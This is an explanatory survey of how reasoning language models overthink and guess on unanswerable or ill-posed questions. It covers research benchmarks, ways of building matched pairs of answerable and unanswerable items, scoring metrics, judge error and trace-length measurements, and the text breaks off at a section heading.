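# Runaway reasoning on unanswerable and ill-posed questions

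## Unanswerable questions, reasoning models and what a good reply does

Some language models write out long reasoning before they answer. When a question has no answer, because it lacks a needed fact, contradicts itself or asks something nobody knows, these models often write far more than they would for a sound question. Then they guess or reach their length limit instead of saying what is wrong. Even a very short question can cause this. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, asked DeepSeek-R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek had released that January, "What is the value of a?" with no other information about a. R1 generated thousands of tokens over several minutes and then answered 2.

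### Reasoning models and their training

A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, roughly three quarters of an English word. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of intermediate steps, called a trace, before its final answer. Researchers measure the trace's length in tokens. In R1's output, one marker opens the trace and another closes it, and the answer follows. A non-reasoning model, also called an instruct model, is trained to follow instructions but not to write long traces. OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, may show a few lines of working on a school problem, but it soon gives its answer.

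Most of the difference comes from one stage of training. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) started from a model that had only learned to predict text and gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a program can check. The model produced 16 complete responses, or rollouts, for each question. In this outcome-based training, a fixed rule scored each rollout on whether the final answer was right and whether the trace was between its markers, regardless of what the trace contained. Training then made the better-scoring rollouts in each group more likely and the worse-scoring ones less likely. The rule did not reward length, yet responses grew steadily longer, and the model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

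Distillation produces the same kind of model with less compute. Developers train another model, usually a smaller one, to reproduce responses written by a reasoning model. DeepSeek trained several small models on R1's responses this way, and they also write long traces.

Training that uses a rule to check final answers needs a correct answer to check against. According to *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026), such training often assumes that a valid solution exists, and so may overlook what the model does when the premises are flawed.

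### When the premises do not fix an answer

Fan and colleagues give a formal definition of a missing-premise question. Let Q be a question and P = {P₁, …, Pₙ} the premises that come with it. Write F(P, Q) for the set of answers to Q that follow logically from P. Now take one premise away and call the remainder P′. The pair (P′, Q) is a missing-premise question if

|F(P, Q)| = 1 and |F(P′, Q)| ≠ 1,

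where the bars count the members of the set. The full premises support exactly one answer, and without the lost premise they no longer do.

In one of the original school problems, James runs 3 sprints, 3 times a week, and each sprint is 60 metres. The problem asks how many metres he runs in a week. The premises prove exactly one answer, 3 × 3 × 60 = 540. Without the 60 metres, the total is nine times an unknown length, so it could still be 540, or it could be 900 if each sprint is 100 metres. In strict logic, the number of provable answers has dropped to zero, since removing a premise can never let you prove more. People who say such a question has "several answers" are counting the answers that the premises leave open. If the problem had also mentioned the colour of James's shoes, deleting that would have left the answer at 540, and the result would not be a missing-premise question.

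The intact problem and the damaged one form a matched pair that differs only in the missing fact. "What is the value of a?" has no intact version, but it fits the definition if we imagine that someone removed a premise such as a = 5.

The damage can be much harder to see than it is with James. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, use a competition problem in which someone writes a run of consecutive positive integers, beginning with 1, on a blackboard and erases one, leaving an average of 35 7/17. The task is to find the erased number, and the only solution is the numbers 1 to 69 with 7 erased. Without the words "beginning with 1", the numbers 27 to 44 with 37 erased fit just as well. After ordinary outcome-based training, a model given this altered version assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. This sort of guess is hard to catch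 because it works when checked against the question as it stands. The same model, after training that included some unanswerable problems, identified the start and length of the run as unknown and replied that it did not know the answer.

### Kinds of fault

A question can be unanswerable for reasons other than a missing premise. In *Benchmarking Hallucination in Large Language Models based on Unanswerable Math Word Problem*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2024) counted a problem as unanswerable if it had no solution or no unique one, and sorted 2,600 such problems by what was wrong with them. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) gathered more than 35,000 unanswerable questions on subjects from medicine to moral dilemmas. The faults that matter most here are listed below, with what it would take to fix each one.

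| Fault | Example | What would mend it | Example from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing premise | "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?" | The dog's weight | Kirichenko and colleagues |
| Undefined term | "What is the value of ln(a + b)?" | Values for a and b | Fan and colleagues |
| Contradiction | A baker makes 13 cakes and sells 91 of them | A correction to one of the numbers | Sun and colleagues |
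| False premise | "Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?" | Dropping the wings | Kirichenko and colleagues |
| Mismatched question | A story about Paco's cookies, then "How many pencils does she have?" | The question that belongs to the story | Fan and colleagues |
| No known answer | "Where are all aliens located?" | Nothing the user could add | Shi and colleagues |

These categories overlap. Sun and colleagues classify the baker problem differently, as a missing question, because it ends with "How many?" and never says of what. Nearly half of their unanswerable problems can't be solved because a quantity is vague, such as "some" emails in the morning, which could count as either a missing premise or an undefined term. The formal definition does not help with contradictions, because they come from what the question includes rather than what it omits.

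Some undefined terms can be hard to notice. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a problem that defines [n] as the sum of the factors of n and asks for 11. The factors of 11 sum to 12 and those of 12 sum to 28, so the answer is 28. The altered version is the same except that the definition holds only for n below 10. [11] is now undefined, but a model that overlooks the limit still returns 28.

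Kirichenko and colleagues distinguish questions with no known answer from underspecified ones by whether more detail would help. A question that depends on a dog's weight can be answered once the owner weighs the dog, but nobody can say where all aliens are. Questions with no known answer can also go out of date. A problem that was open when someone wrote the test may be solved by the time a model is tested, in which case the label is wrong and the model is right to answer.

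### Unanswerable, hard and merely easy

Whether a question is unanswerable depends on the question, not on who is trying to answer it. *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025) distinguishes "objective unsolvability" from "subjective capability". An AIME problem has one correct answer even if a given model can't find it. A better model, or the same model with more time, might succeed. No amount of skill will recover the distance in the question about James's sprints.

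In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) address problems that have an answer but are too hard for the model. They want the model to stop and say that it is stuck, or hand the task to another model. Ordinary outcome-based training teaches it to make a guess that is unlikely to be right. One of the traces they print, from a model trained that way, ends with a statement that time is short and a guess of 1. This failure looks very like the one on unanswerable questions, but the right reply differs. The model should admit that it could not find the answer to a hard problem, but if a question is unanswerable, it should say that there is no answer and explain why. A bare "I don't know" leaves the user unable to tell whether to try a stronger model or look for a number they forgot to type.

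It can take work to tell the cases apart. In the blackboard problem, the missing starting point becomes clear only after a few lines of algebra leave two unknowns. Fan and colleagues say that finding the gap in their competition problems also takes a good deal of mathematics. A long trace on an unanswerable question is therefore not automatically a fault. It becomes one when the model keeps reasoning after the gap is clear, or reasons at length about a question like "What is the value of a?", where the gap is clear from the start.

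Reasoning models also answer easy questions at needless length, a separate problem that researchers call overthinking. A stock example is a model that spends hundreds of tokens on 2 plus 3. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that R1 overthinks simple questions. The answer is usually right, so overthinking wastes only time and computing. Fan and colleagues identify ordinary overthinking by whether one model writes much more than another on the same sound question, and the missing-premise kind by the extra tokens a model writes because a premise is missing.

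### What a good reply does

The right response is usually called abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues define it as refraining from a direct answer, which includes expressing uncertainty or pointing to the part of the question that nobody can answer. Tong and colleagues rank five possible replies to a missing-premise question, illustrated here with James's sprints. The best reply is to ask how long each sprint is. The second is to leave the length unknown and say that he runs nine times the length of one sprint. The third is a plain statement that the problem does not give enough information, which is safe but less useful to the user. The fourth is "assuming 60-metre sprints, 540 metres", and the last is "540 metres" with no mention that anything was missing.

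Their low mark for a stated assumption is debatable, since people often make reasonable assumptions and say so, but a case from Fan and colleagues supports it. The question says that Kyle bought last year's best-selling book for $19.50 and asks for the original price. GPT-4o replied that it needed the discount and offered to work out the price once it had that. R1 noted several times in its trace that the problem gives no discount, then assumed 25% because old best-sellers are often marked down, and answered $26. R1 did disclose the assumption, but nothing in the question supports it, and a reader who looks only at the last line sees an invented price. In the terms of *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026), R1 correctly answered a question the user didn't ask, since $19.50 is 75% of $26.

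It seems important that the final answer states any assumption it depends on. A good conditional answer is "If the discount was 25%, the original price was $26; what was the discount?", which gives the reader a number, shows what it depends on and asks for the missing fact. The stakes matter too. For the dog on prednisone, guessing the weight means guessing the dose, so the only decent reply is to ask what the dog weighs.

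Questions with other faults need different replies. For the question about winged leopards, Kirichenko and colleagues accept "Leopards don't have wings", and a model may then answer a corrected version of the question. For the question about aliens, the model should say that nobody knows, because asking the user for more details would not help. Asking is therefore preferable only when someone could supply the missing fact.

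A good reply also arrives in reasonable time. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning traces are at least as long for unanswerable questions as for answerable ones. According to the paper, it is rational for a model to stop once it has identified the missing information.

R1 produced both a confident guess and an endless trace about Kyle's book, but the two failures have different effects. The guess harms anyone who relies on it and, as Arora and colleagues observe, leaves the user to check it. The endless trace wastes time and money, and if the model hits its token limit, the user gets no answer, which is annoying but not misleading.

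Short replies and abstention also don't always go together in practice. On the damaged school problems of Fan and colleagues, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 abstained 55.7% of the time, slightly more than any of the five non-reasoning models, but wrote over twice as much as it did for the intact versions. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a non-reasoning model, kept its replies short and abstained on only 44%. Capping tokens might only make a model like R1 guess faster, and a model that learns to abstain may still use thousands of tokens before doing so.

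## Building and scoring a test of unanswerable questions

A test has to measure reply length and abstention separately, because short replies and abstention do not always go together. It also needs questions that really have no answer, each paired with a similar one that does. Unanswerable questions are harder to write than they seem, and several published sets contain some that a sensible person could answer.

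### Ways of making the questions

The simplest items are formulas in which at least one letter has no value. Fan and colleagues wrote a program that generated 50 of them by combining numbers, letters and operators, including the ln(a + b) question. The missing value is obvious, so a long trace on these items is wasted. But the items have no answerable versions for comparison, and few users would ask such questions.

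For a second set, the researchers shuffled the stories and questions of SVAMP, a collection of elementary word problems. They picked 300 of the results by hand, because a random swap can leave a problem solvable. For example, two stories about cookies might trade questions and both still have answers. These items test whether a model checks that the question belongs to the story.

Their other two sets remove a single premise. From GSM8K, a widely used collection of grade-school word problems, Fan and colleagues took problems with two or three numerical conditions and deleted one condition at random. They then discarded by hand any that people could still solve, which left 582. No such rule worked for MATH, a collection of competition problems, so they read through 500 of them and altered 58. A model has to work out what these problems need before it can tell that something is missing. Only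 the GSM8K and MATH items have answerable twins. The MATH set is very small. Its published abstention rates are all multiples of 1/52, which suggests that only 52 of the 58 items were scored, so each one moves the rate by about two percentage points.

Kirichenko and colleagues cut much more, deleting everything before the final question in the mathematics and science part of AbstentionBench. One resulting item asks how fast the top of a ladder is sliding when it is 3 metres up, but gives no ladder length and no speed for its foot. Another reads "Where did they meet, and where is the chain heading?" A great deal is missing, but many of these items keep their four answer options, which suggests that one of the options is right. On the ladder problem s1.1, a reasoning model built from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, tried several lengths in its trace, worked backwards from the options and chose one. The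 twins also differ in prompt length, since one may be a full paragraph and the other a single line, so they are a poor basis for comparing trace lengths.

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) uses a more exact method. It represents a problem as a set of variables, the constraints that link them, the values already given, and a target variable y. The problem is underspecified if the constraints and given values do not determine y. In the paper's example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the question is how many she has now. If x₀ is the number she had and x₁ is the number she ate, then y = x₀ − x₁ and x₁ = 1, but x₀ is unknown. In every QuestBench item, one more value is enough to determine y.

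This lets the test measure more than abstention. The model chooses from a list which variable to ask about, and it gets no credit for asking how many eggs Janet ate, because the problem already gives that number. Besides school arithmetic, the test covers 1,150 logic puzzles and 7,500 block-stacking problems. The drawback is that a list of possible questions is a hint that something may be missing. In a runaway trace, the model notices this without a hint but fails to turn it into an answer. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* drops the list and poses the school problems as ordinary questions, with GSM8K originals as the answerable half.

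Li and colleagues also distinguish underspecification from ambiguity. An ambiguous question has several readings, each with its own answer, so a test should not label it unanswerable.

Writing unanswerable questions by hand is slow, so two groups had a model write them. Shi and colleagues built Synthetic Unanswerable Math (SUM) by giving competition problems to o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, which chose one of five alterations for each problem or declined if none suited.

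| Alteration in SUM | Original problem | Altered problem |
|---|---|---|
| Key information deleted | Consecutive integers "beginning with 1", one erased | The starting point is gone |
| Key information made vague | Subsets of the numbers 1 to 2015 | Subsets of "some positive integers" |
| Unrealistic condition | A polynomial with values listed at 1, 4, 7 and so on | The list ends on a number that its own pattern never reaches |
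| Unrelated object | The angle between a clock's hands at 2:15 | The question asks for "the previous angle" |
| Question deleted | One fact about an average, then a question | The question is gone |

*Large Language Models Struggle with Unreasonability in Math Problems* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026) presents the other model-made set, the Unreasonable Math Problems benchmark. DeepSeek-R1 edited problems from four public sets under hand-written rules, and a filter kept only variants worded much like the original. People then checked each variant and discarded or revised those where the flaw was absent or too obvious. The benchmark has 1,129 pairs of original and edited problems, each with an explanation of what is wrong. Based on the shares given for each source, only about 130 of the edited problems lack a needed value, and roughly two thirds rest on a false assumption or conflicting conditions.

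### One matched pair, step by step

Here is an invented school problem: "A bakery fills 12 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 70 rolls. How many rolls are left?" If t is the number of trays, r the number of rolls per tray, s the number sold and y the number left, then y = t × r − s = 12 × 8 − 70 = 26.

The next step is to choose a value to remove. Without r, the number of rolls per tray, the problem gives only y = 12r − 70, where y is the number of rolls left. Finding two values of r that fit the rest of the problem but give different answers proves that the question can't be answered without r. Here, 8 rolls per tray would leave 26 rolls, and 10 would leave 50.

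Removing the sale instead would have left the question answerable. Given "A bakery fills 12 trays with 8 rolls each. How many rolls are left?", a reader would assume that no rolls were sold and answer 96. Deleting a fact that everyone knows, such as "a week has 7 days", also leaves a question answerable.

The next step is to reword the damaged version so that it reads naturally, changing nothing else: "A bakery fills 12 trays with rolls and sells 70 rolls. How many rolls are left?" The names, order and final question should match the original, so that any difference in the traces comes from the missing number. The test writer should record the original answer (26), the missing variable (r) and why the new version has no single answer. Someone who doesn't know which version is which should then try to solve both. If they answer the damaged one without hesitation, the test writer should find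 out what they assumed.

### Items that stay answerable

Shi and colleagues checked 300 random samples to see whether the alterations had worked. Two of them did the checking themselves because many of the problems come from olympiads and the team did not trust crowd workers to judge them. The two judged 86.93% of o3-mini's alterations valid, against 66.78% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o often left the question answerable or broke it in a trivial way.

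The two reviewers did not always agree. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.519. Kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of items on which the reviewers agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Suppose each reviewer passed 77% of the items, about the average for the two models. Chance agreement is then 0.77² + 0.23² ≈ 0.65, and a kappa of 0.519 means that they agreed on about 83%. On that assumption, two experts disagreed on one item in six before they talked it over, which is more than the one in eight that they finally rejected from o3-mini. People checked all 246 items in the SUM test set, so the rejected share matters mainly for the much larger training set.

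Even the examples in Shi and colleagues' paper are debatable. At 2:15 the hands of a clock are 22.5 degrees apart, and someone asked for "the previous angle" right after that angle was mentioned would probably say 22.5. In the polynomial problem, the alteration swaps the ends of two lists, which a mathematician might take for a misprint and silently correct. It is reasonable for a model to make the same correction, though its answer should mention it.

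Other test sets have similar problems. In an example from Ma and colleagues, Zaid spends two thirds of a $6,000 salary on rent, donates three quarters of the rest and gives his daughter $700. That leaves −$200, which they count as an unreasonable answer, but "he is $200 short" seems a good reply. The formula program of Fan and colleagues excludes letters that stand for well-known constants, yet one of its items is ((γ)) + Ξ, and mathematicians use γ for the Euler–Mascheroni constant, about 0.577. The item is still unanswerable because Ξ has no value.

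People fill gaps by default too. In the human study in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning*, participants asked who the prime minister is might name the one in their own country. For similar reasons, Kirichenko and colleagues dropped a whole dataset of web searches, because many made sense without the deleted context, and another of time-dependent questions, because those had several answers rather than none.

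The label "unanswerable" can become outdated for news questions, as it can for open problems. Kirichenko and colleagues gave some news questions this label because the answers changed between October and December 2024, after the tested models' training data ended. The data used to train a model in 2026 may include the new answers.

### The river-crossing dispute

A test can also contain impossible items that its makers believe are solvable. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), researchers at Apple gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size and reported that performance collapsed beyond a certain point. In one puzzle, River Crossing, pairs made up of an actor and a protecting agent must cross a river in a small boat. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) formally defines a bank as unsafe if an actor is there with another actor's agent but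 without their own.

With a boat for three, the puzzle can be solved only for up to five pairs. Apple also tested models with that boat on six or more pairs and marked them as failing. A model that correctly replied "this is impossible" would have failed too. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated the experiment using only solvable cases, and the models solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs. A widely shared comment had already objected to the unsolvable cases. Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus wrote part of that comment, and according to the news site The Decoder, its human author never meant it as a genuine rebuttal, but the objection is still valid.

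The Apple researchers replied that their finding does not depend on the large cases, because most models already failed at three pairs, which is solvable in 11 moves. They added that six or more pairs need a boat for four, which changes the puzzle so much that it no longer tests planning well. They have a point, because with room for four, two pairs can cross together, one pair can bring the boat back, and the same steps can repeat for any number of pairs without anyone leaving their partner. Success with 100 pairs is therefore weak evidence that a model can solve the harder three-pair puzzle. But the failures at six or more pairs show only that those test items were faulty, since the boat was too small.

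A simple exhaustive search would have caught the mistake. Each person and the boat can be on either bank, so n pairs of people give 2²ⁿ⁺¹ arrangements, or 8,192 for six pairs. A program can search all of them in well under a second. Wherever a solver exists, it should be run on both questions in every test pair to confirm that one has exactly one answer and the other does not.

### The scores, worked on 100 pairs

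Suppose a model is tested on 100 matched pairs with a limit of 10,000 tokens per question. On the intact questions, it gets 88 right and 8 wrong and abstains on 4. On the damaged ones, it abstains on 40, guesses on 45 and runs out of tokens on 15. Its traces average 1,000 tokens on the intact questions and 3,030 on the damaged ones. The last column below shows a useless model that replies "I can't answer that" to everything.

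| Score | Calculation | This model | Always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention rate | 40 of 100 damaged questions | 40% | 100% |
| False abstention | 4 of 100 intact questions | 4% | 100% |
| Accuracy on the answerable twin | 88 of 100 intact questions | 88% | 0% |
| Precision | 40 of all 44 abstentions | 91% | 50% |
| F1 | Combines abstention rate and precision | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Length ratio | 3,030 ÷ 1,000 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

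The useless model has a perfect abstention rate, so that rate means little unless false abstention is reported too. The useless model also has the best F1 score, a common way to combine two scores into one: 2 × precision × abstention rate / (precision + abstention rate). A combined score can therefore hide the failure the twins are meant to expose. Kirichenko and colleagues report precision and F1 but rely mainly on the abstention rate, because they found precision close to 1 on most of their datasets.

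A model may also miss a flaw because the mathematics is too hard for it to reach the step where the gap appears. Ma and colleagues therefore add a "relative score", which counts only damaged questions whose originals the model can reliably solve. If 37 of the 40 abstentions above come from the 88 solved pairs, the relative score is 37/88, or 42%. A large difference between the two rates would suggest that weak mathematical ability explains some of the missed flaws.

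The length ratio can be calculated in two ways. Dividing one average by the other gives most weight to long traces, while averaging the ratio for each pair gives every pair equal weight. If one pair goes from 200 tokens to 2,000 and another stays at 5,000, the ratio of the averages is 3,500/2,600, or about 1.3, but the average of the ratios is (10 + 1)/2, or 5.5. Both methods are valid, so a report should state which it uses and preferably show the spread. The abstention rate is also uncertain, since with 100 items, chance alone can move a rate of 40% by about ten points either way.

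### Choices that move the result

DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.83 out of 1 on the GSM8K part of Ma and colleagues' test, but abstained on only 16.5% of the GSM8K items that Fan and colleagues had made unanswerable. Some of that gap must come from the items, since a contradiction is a different fault from a missing number. But the two groups also asked the questions and scored the answers differently.

Tests differ in whether the prompt explicitly permits the model to abstain. Fan and colleagues added no instructions to their questions. Shi and colleagues ended every question with a line telling the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. The prompt in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning* warns that information may be missing and tells the model to stop as soon as it finds a gap. A test without such permission shows what an ordinary user would get, while a test with it shows whether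 the model can spot the fault when told that there may be one.

The wording of the prompt can change scores substantially. When Ma and colleagues added one sentence asking for the problems to be solved "with criticism", Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on flawed problems rose from 43.6% to 66.9%, while its accuracy on sound ones fell by 1.4 points. A small reasoning model distilled from R1 improved less, from 63.1% to 69.5%. Kirichenko and colleagues also raised abstention with a longer instruction, without much loss of precision.

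Prompt wording also affects trace length. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning*, traces grew by about 290 tokens on unanswerable questions and 160 on answerable ones when the prompt included a statement that the task was very important and a request for detailed reasoning. A length ratio measured under one prompt may therefore not hold under another.

In the invented batch, 15 traces hit the token cap. If all the other traces, on both halves, finish in under 4,000 tokens, and those on the damaged questions average 1,800, the same model gets very different length ratios depending on the cap.

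| Treatment of the 15 long traces | Average on damaged questions | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 1,800 | 1.8 |
| Cut at 4,000 and counted | 2,130 | 2.1 |
| Cut at 10,000 and counted | 3,030 | 3.0 |
| Allowed to finish, at 20,000 on average | 4,530 | 4.5 |

Excluding traces cut off at the length cap is the worst choice, because it removes the behaviour under study. It also inflates the abstention rate. If 40% of traces end in abstention and 15% are cut off, excluding the cut-off traces raises the rate from 40% to 47% (40/85). The safest practice is to count each cut-off trace as a failure to abstain, record its length as the cap, and report the number of such traces separately.

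Kirichenko and colleagues instead stopped each trace at 4,000 tokens and made the model write a final answer of up to 4,000 more tokens. This gives every question a reply to mark, but it can't show how long the model would have kept reasoning. They also inserted the words "Final Answer" at the cutoff, which may have nudged the models towards giving an answer.

A language model used as a judge to classify responses can read the whole output, including the reasoning trace, or only the end. Fan and colleagues showed their judge the last two paragraphs, so a reply that explains the missing premise early and then ends with a number may count as a plain guess. If a trace has no final reply, the judge sees whatever the model was writing when it stopped. Kirichenko and colleagues normally judged only the final reply. When they included the traces, measured abstention rose and precision fell, because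 traces contain doubts even about questions that reasoning models go on to answer correctly. Doubt in the trace is worth measuring, but as a separate score, because the final reply matters most to the user.

**Conditional answers.** The published scoring rules differ most on replies that are partly right. Here is how four of them would probably treat replies to the problem about James's sprints when the 60-metre distance is removed.

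| Reply | Fan and colleagues | Kirichenko and colleagues | Shi and colleagues | Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The sprint length is missing. What is it?" | Abstains | Abstains | No credit | Full credit |
| "Nine times the length of one sprint" | Answers | Unclear | No credit | Half credit or none |
| "Assuming 60-metre sprints, 540 metres" | Answers | Probably abstains | No credit | Half credit or none |
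| "I don't know" | Unclear | Abstains | Full credit | Little or none |

Shi and colleagues look for the exact words "I don't know", so the most helpful reply in the table gets no credit. Fan and colleagues look for a statement that the conditions are insufficient, so a bare "I don't know" does not count. Kirichenko and colleagues count a sufficiently clear caveat as abstention. Ma and colleagues give 1 for identifying the flaw and proposing a valid fix, 0.5 for a partial or vague explanation, and 0 for missing the flaw. It is better to record conditional answers as a separate category, so that readers can count them as either abstentions or answers.

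**Judge error.** To check their judge, a small model called Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Kirichenko and colleagues labelled 300 responses by hand and kept half for the final test. The judge agreed with the human labels 88% of the time. It caught 83% of real abstentions, and 86% of the responses it called abstentions really were. Together these figures imply that it also mislabelled about 9% of ordinary answers as abstentions. If it made errors at the same rates everywhere, a model with a true abstention rate of a would appear to have

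0.83a + 0.09(1 − a).

The judge makes models look more alike than they are. A true rate of 10% would appear as 16%, and one of 90% as 76%. The invented model's 40% would barely change, appearing as 39%, but its false abstention rate would be distorted most, with the true 4% appearing as 12%.

The errors are probably not so even. The judge's prompt includes a label for whether the model should abstain, with a warning that the label may be wrong. A judge that relies on the label would find few false abstentions, which may partly explain the high precision that Kirichenko and colleagues report. The hand-labelled responses came only from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, which are not reasoning models. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning* nevertheless uses almost the same prompt, with a different judge, to score reasoning models.

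A stronger judge does not remove the problem. As the judge, GPT-4o was right 96% of the time when it reported an abstention, but it caught only 77% of all abstentions. Anyone running such a test should label a sample of replies by hand, without looking at the expected labels. The sample should come from the models under test and from both halves of the pairs.

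## Measuring how much longer the traces become

The school problems give the cleanest measurements because Fan and colleagues deleted one number from each, so every altered problem can be compared with its original. The researchers counted every token in a response, including the final answer, and averaged the counts separately for the altered and original problems.

| Model | Intact question | Number deleted | Extra tokens | Length ratio |
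|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B distilled from R1 | 519 | 2,302 | 1,783 | 4.4 |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 1,132 | 3.9 |
| s1.1 | 1,679 | 5,024 | 3,345 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 2,020 | 2.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 1,896 | 4,780 | 2,884 | 2.5 |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 490 | 2.4 |
| o1-mini | 449 | 762 | 313 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | −10 | 0.95 |

QwQ-32B is a reasoning model from Alibaba, and o1-mini is a smaller version of o1. GPT-4o is the only non-reasoning model in the table. Every reasoning model wrote more when the number was missing, usually two to four times as much.

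The models rank differently by ratio than by extra tokens. QwQ has a lower ratio than o3-mini but adds more than twice as many tokens, because its traces are already long on sound questions. The ratio better shows how much a fault changes a model's behaviour, while the extra tokens determine the added cost and waiting time.

GPT-4o and the other four non-reasoning models wrote 3% to 34% less on the damaged questions, so a missing number doesn't necessarily make a model write more. Some of those short replies were guesses, but a reply that asks for the missing number can be just as short.

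In the paper's main table of lengths, the s1.1 row repeats every figure for intact questions from the QwQ row, including the 1,896 tokens, which looks like a copying error. The ratio of 3.0 above is instead calculated from the 1,679 tokens given for s1.1 in a bar chart in the same paper. With 1,896 tokens, the ratio would be 2.6. The lengths for competition problems contain more repeats of this kind, so they are not safe to use.

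Fan and colleagues ran the open models with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. This can trap a model in a loop, since repeated text makes further repetition more likely. But greedy decoding can't explain the whole effect, because the OpenAI models ran at their default settings and o3-mini still wrote almost four times as much.

The bare formulas, such as ln(a + b), have no intact versions to compare against, so they have no length ratio. All the reasoning models except o3-mini wrote even longer responses to them than to the damaged school problems. The distilled Qwen model averaged 12,911 tokens, QwQ 7,937 and R1 4,757, while GPT-4o averaged 338. With only 50 formulas, a minority of runaway responses can dominate the average. For example, if 15 of the distilled model's responses had run to 32,000 tokens, the other 35 would have had to average only about 4,700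 to produce the same figure.

On the mismatched questions, such as the one that tells a story about cookies and then asks about pencils, the distilled model averaged 921 tokens. The fourteenfold difference is likely because symbols give the model more to guess from. A Greek letter has conventional meanings in many fields, but a story about cookies gives no basis for guessing a number of pencils. How well the fault is hidden can't explain the difference, because a person can spot either fault at a glance.

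### What fills the extra text

The response of s1.1 to the formula ((γ)) + Ξ is an example of this guessing. The model began sensibly by noting that γ often means the Euler–Mascheroni constant and that Ξ could stand for various things. It then tried adding the number of letters in "gamma" (5) to the position of Ξ in the Greek alphabet (14) to get 19. Fan and colleagues omit the next 67 paragraphs. Near the end, the model was still bringing up a programming language, surface tension and shear strain. It settled on Greek numerals, in which γ is 3 and Ξ is 60, and answered 63.

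Fan and colleagues identify five activities in another s1.1 response: rereading the question, recalling background knowledge, trying out assumptions, doubting its own reasoning, and pausing to check earlier steps. They also describe models guessing what the user intended. R1's trace on the price of Kyle's book contains most of these behaviors. It quotes the question, notes that the problem may be incomplete, and raises the possibility that the question might really be a test of sales tax or profit margins.

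Counts of particular words show how R1's responses to the school problems changed. A step here is a block of text between blank lines, and all figures are averages per response.

| Count in R1's responses | Intact question | Number deleted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Perhaps", "maybe", "might" and the like | 4.3 | 44.7 | 10.4 |
| "Alternatively" | 1.7 | 16.9 | 9.9 |
| "But" | 7.3 | 49.4 | 6.8 |
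| "Wait" | 3.5 | 14.4 | 4.1 |
| "Check" | 2.5 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Steps | 21.2 | 54.2 | 2.6 |

R1 wrote more steps on damaged questions, but step length stayed at just under 60 tokens on both intact and damaged questions. Uses of words that introduce a guess grew about four times as fast as the text. Uses of "check" grew more slowly than the text, so their rate fell from 2.0 to 1.2 per thousand tokens. These counts suggest that most of the added text is new guesses and objections to them rather than verification, though a model can recheck something without using the word "check". GPT-4o wrote fewer steps on damaged questions, 4.7 compared with 6.2 on intact ones.

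Fan and colleagues also tested how repetitive the text was. They used a small language model to turn each step of s1.1's responses into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared pairs of steps u and v by their cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

This is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and about 0 if the steps have nothing in common. The average was 0.50 on damaged questions and 0.45 on intact ones.

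Such a small difference proves very little alone. It comes from one model, and from the first 50 steps of responses that had more than 50. s1.1 averaged 80 steps on damaged questions but only 29 on intact ones, so the intact responses in this comparison are unusually long and may be repetitive themselves. The subject matter could also explain the gap, because steps about the same missing number will resemble each other more than steps that carry out different calculations, even if no step repeats another. The similarity scores also varied less on damaged questions, but far more of those responses probably passed the 50-step cut, and averaging over more responses reduces variation.

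Ma and colleagues used a measure of how varied the vocabulary is. For a response of T tokens in which token i makes up a share pᵢ, they calculated

H = (−Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ) / log₂ T,

which is low when a few tokens make up much of the response. On flawed problems it fell by 0.1 to 0.15 on average for reasoning models. Ma and colleagues divide by log₂ T to make responses of different lengths comparable, but this overcorrects. A response that used 250 different tokens equally often would score 0.80 if it were 1,000 tokens long and 0.67 if it were 4,000. That is a drop of 0.13 from length alone, with no need for a single repeated sentence.

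Their count of repeated ten-token sequences is better evidence, because ordinary prose seldom repeats a sequence that long. The count rose on flawed problems for almost every model, and it rose most for reasoning models. It also depends partly on length, since longer responses have more chances to repeat a sequence. But greedy decoding can't be the cause of the reasoning models' repetition, because Ma and colleagues used some randomness when sampling from them.

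Individual responses are clearer evidence that some models get stuck. *DNR Bench* (Hashemi, Bamgbose and colleagues, 2025) describes a prompt about a child's concert stall by a lake, which gives the date, the distance from a road and the tempo of the music, then asks for the colour of the stage curtains. A 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 wrote more than 27,000 tokens in response and repeated one passage 120 times, trying to derive a colour from the numbers 1 and 17. On ((γ)) + Ξ, by contrast, s1.1 kept producing new ideas, but average length does not distinguish these two failures.

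### Why the published sizes differ so much

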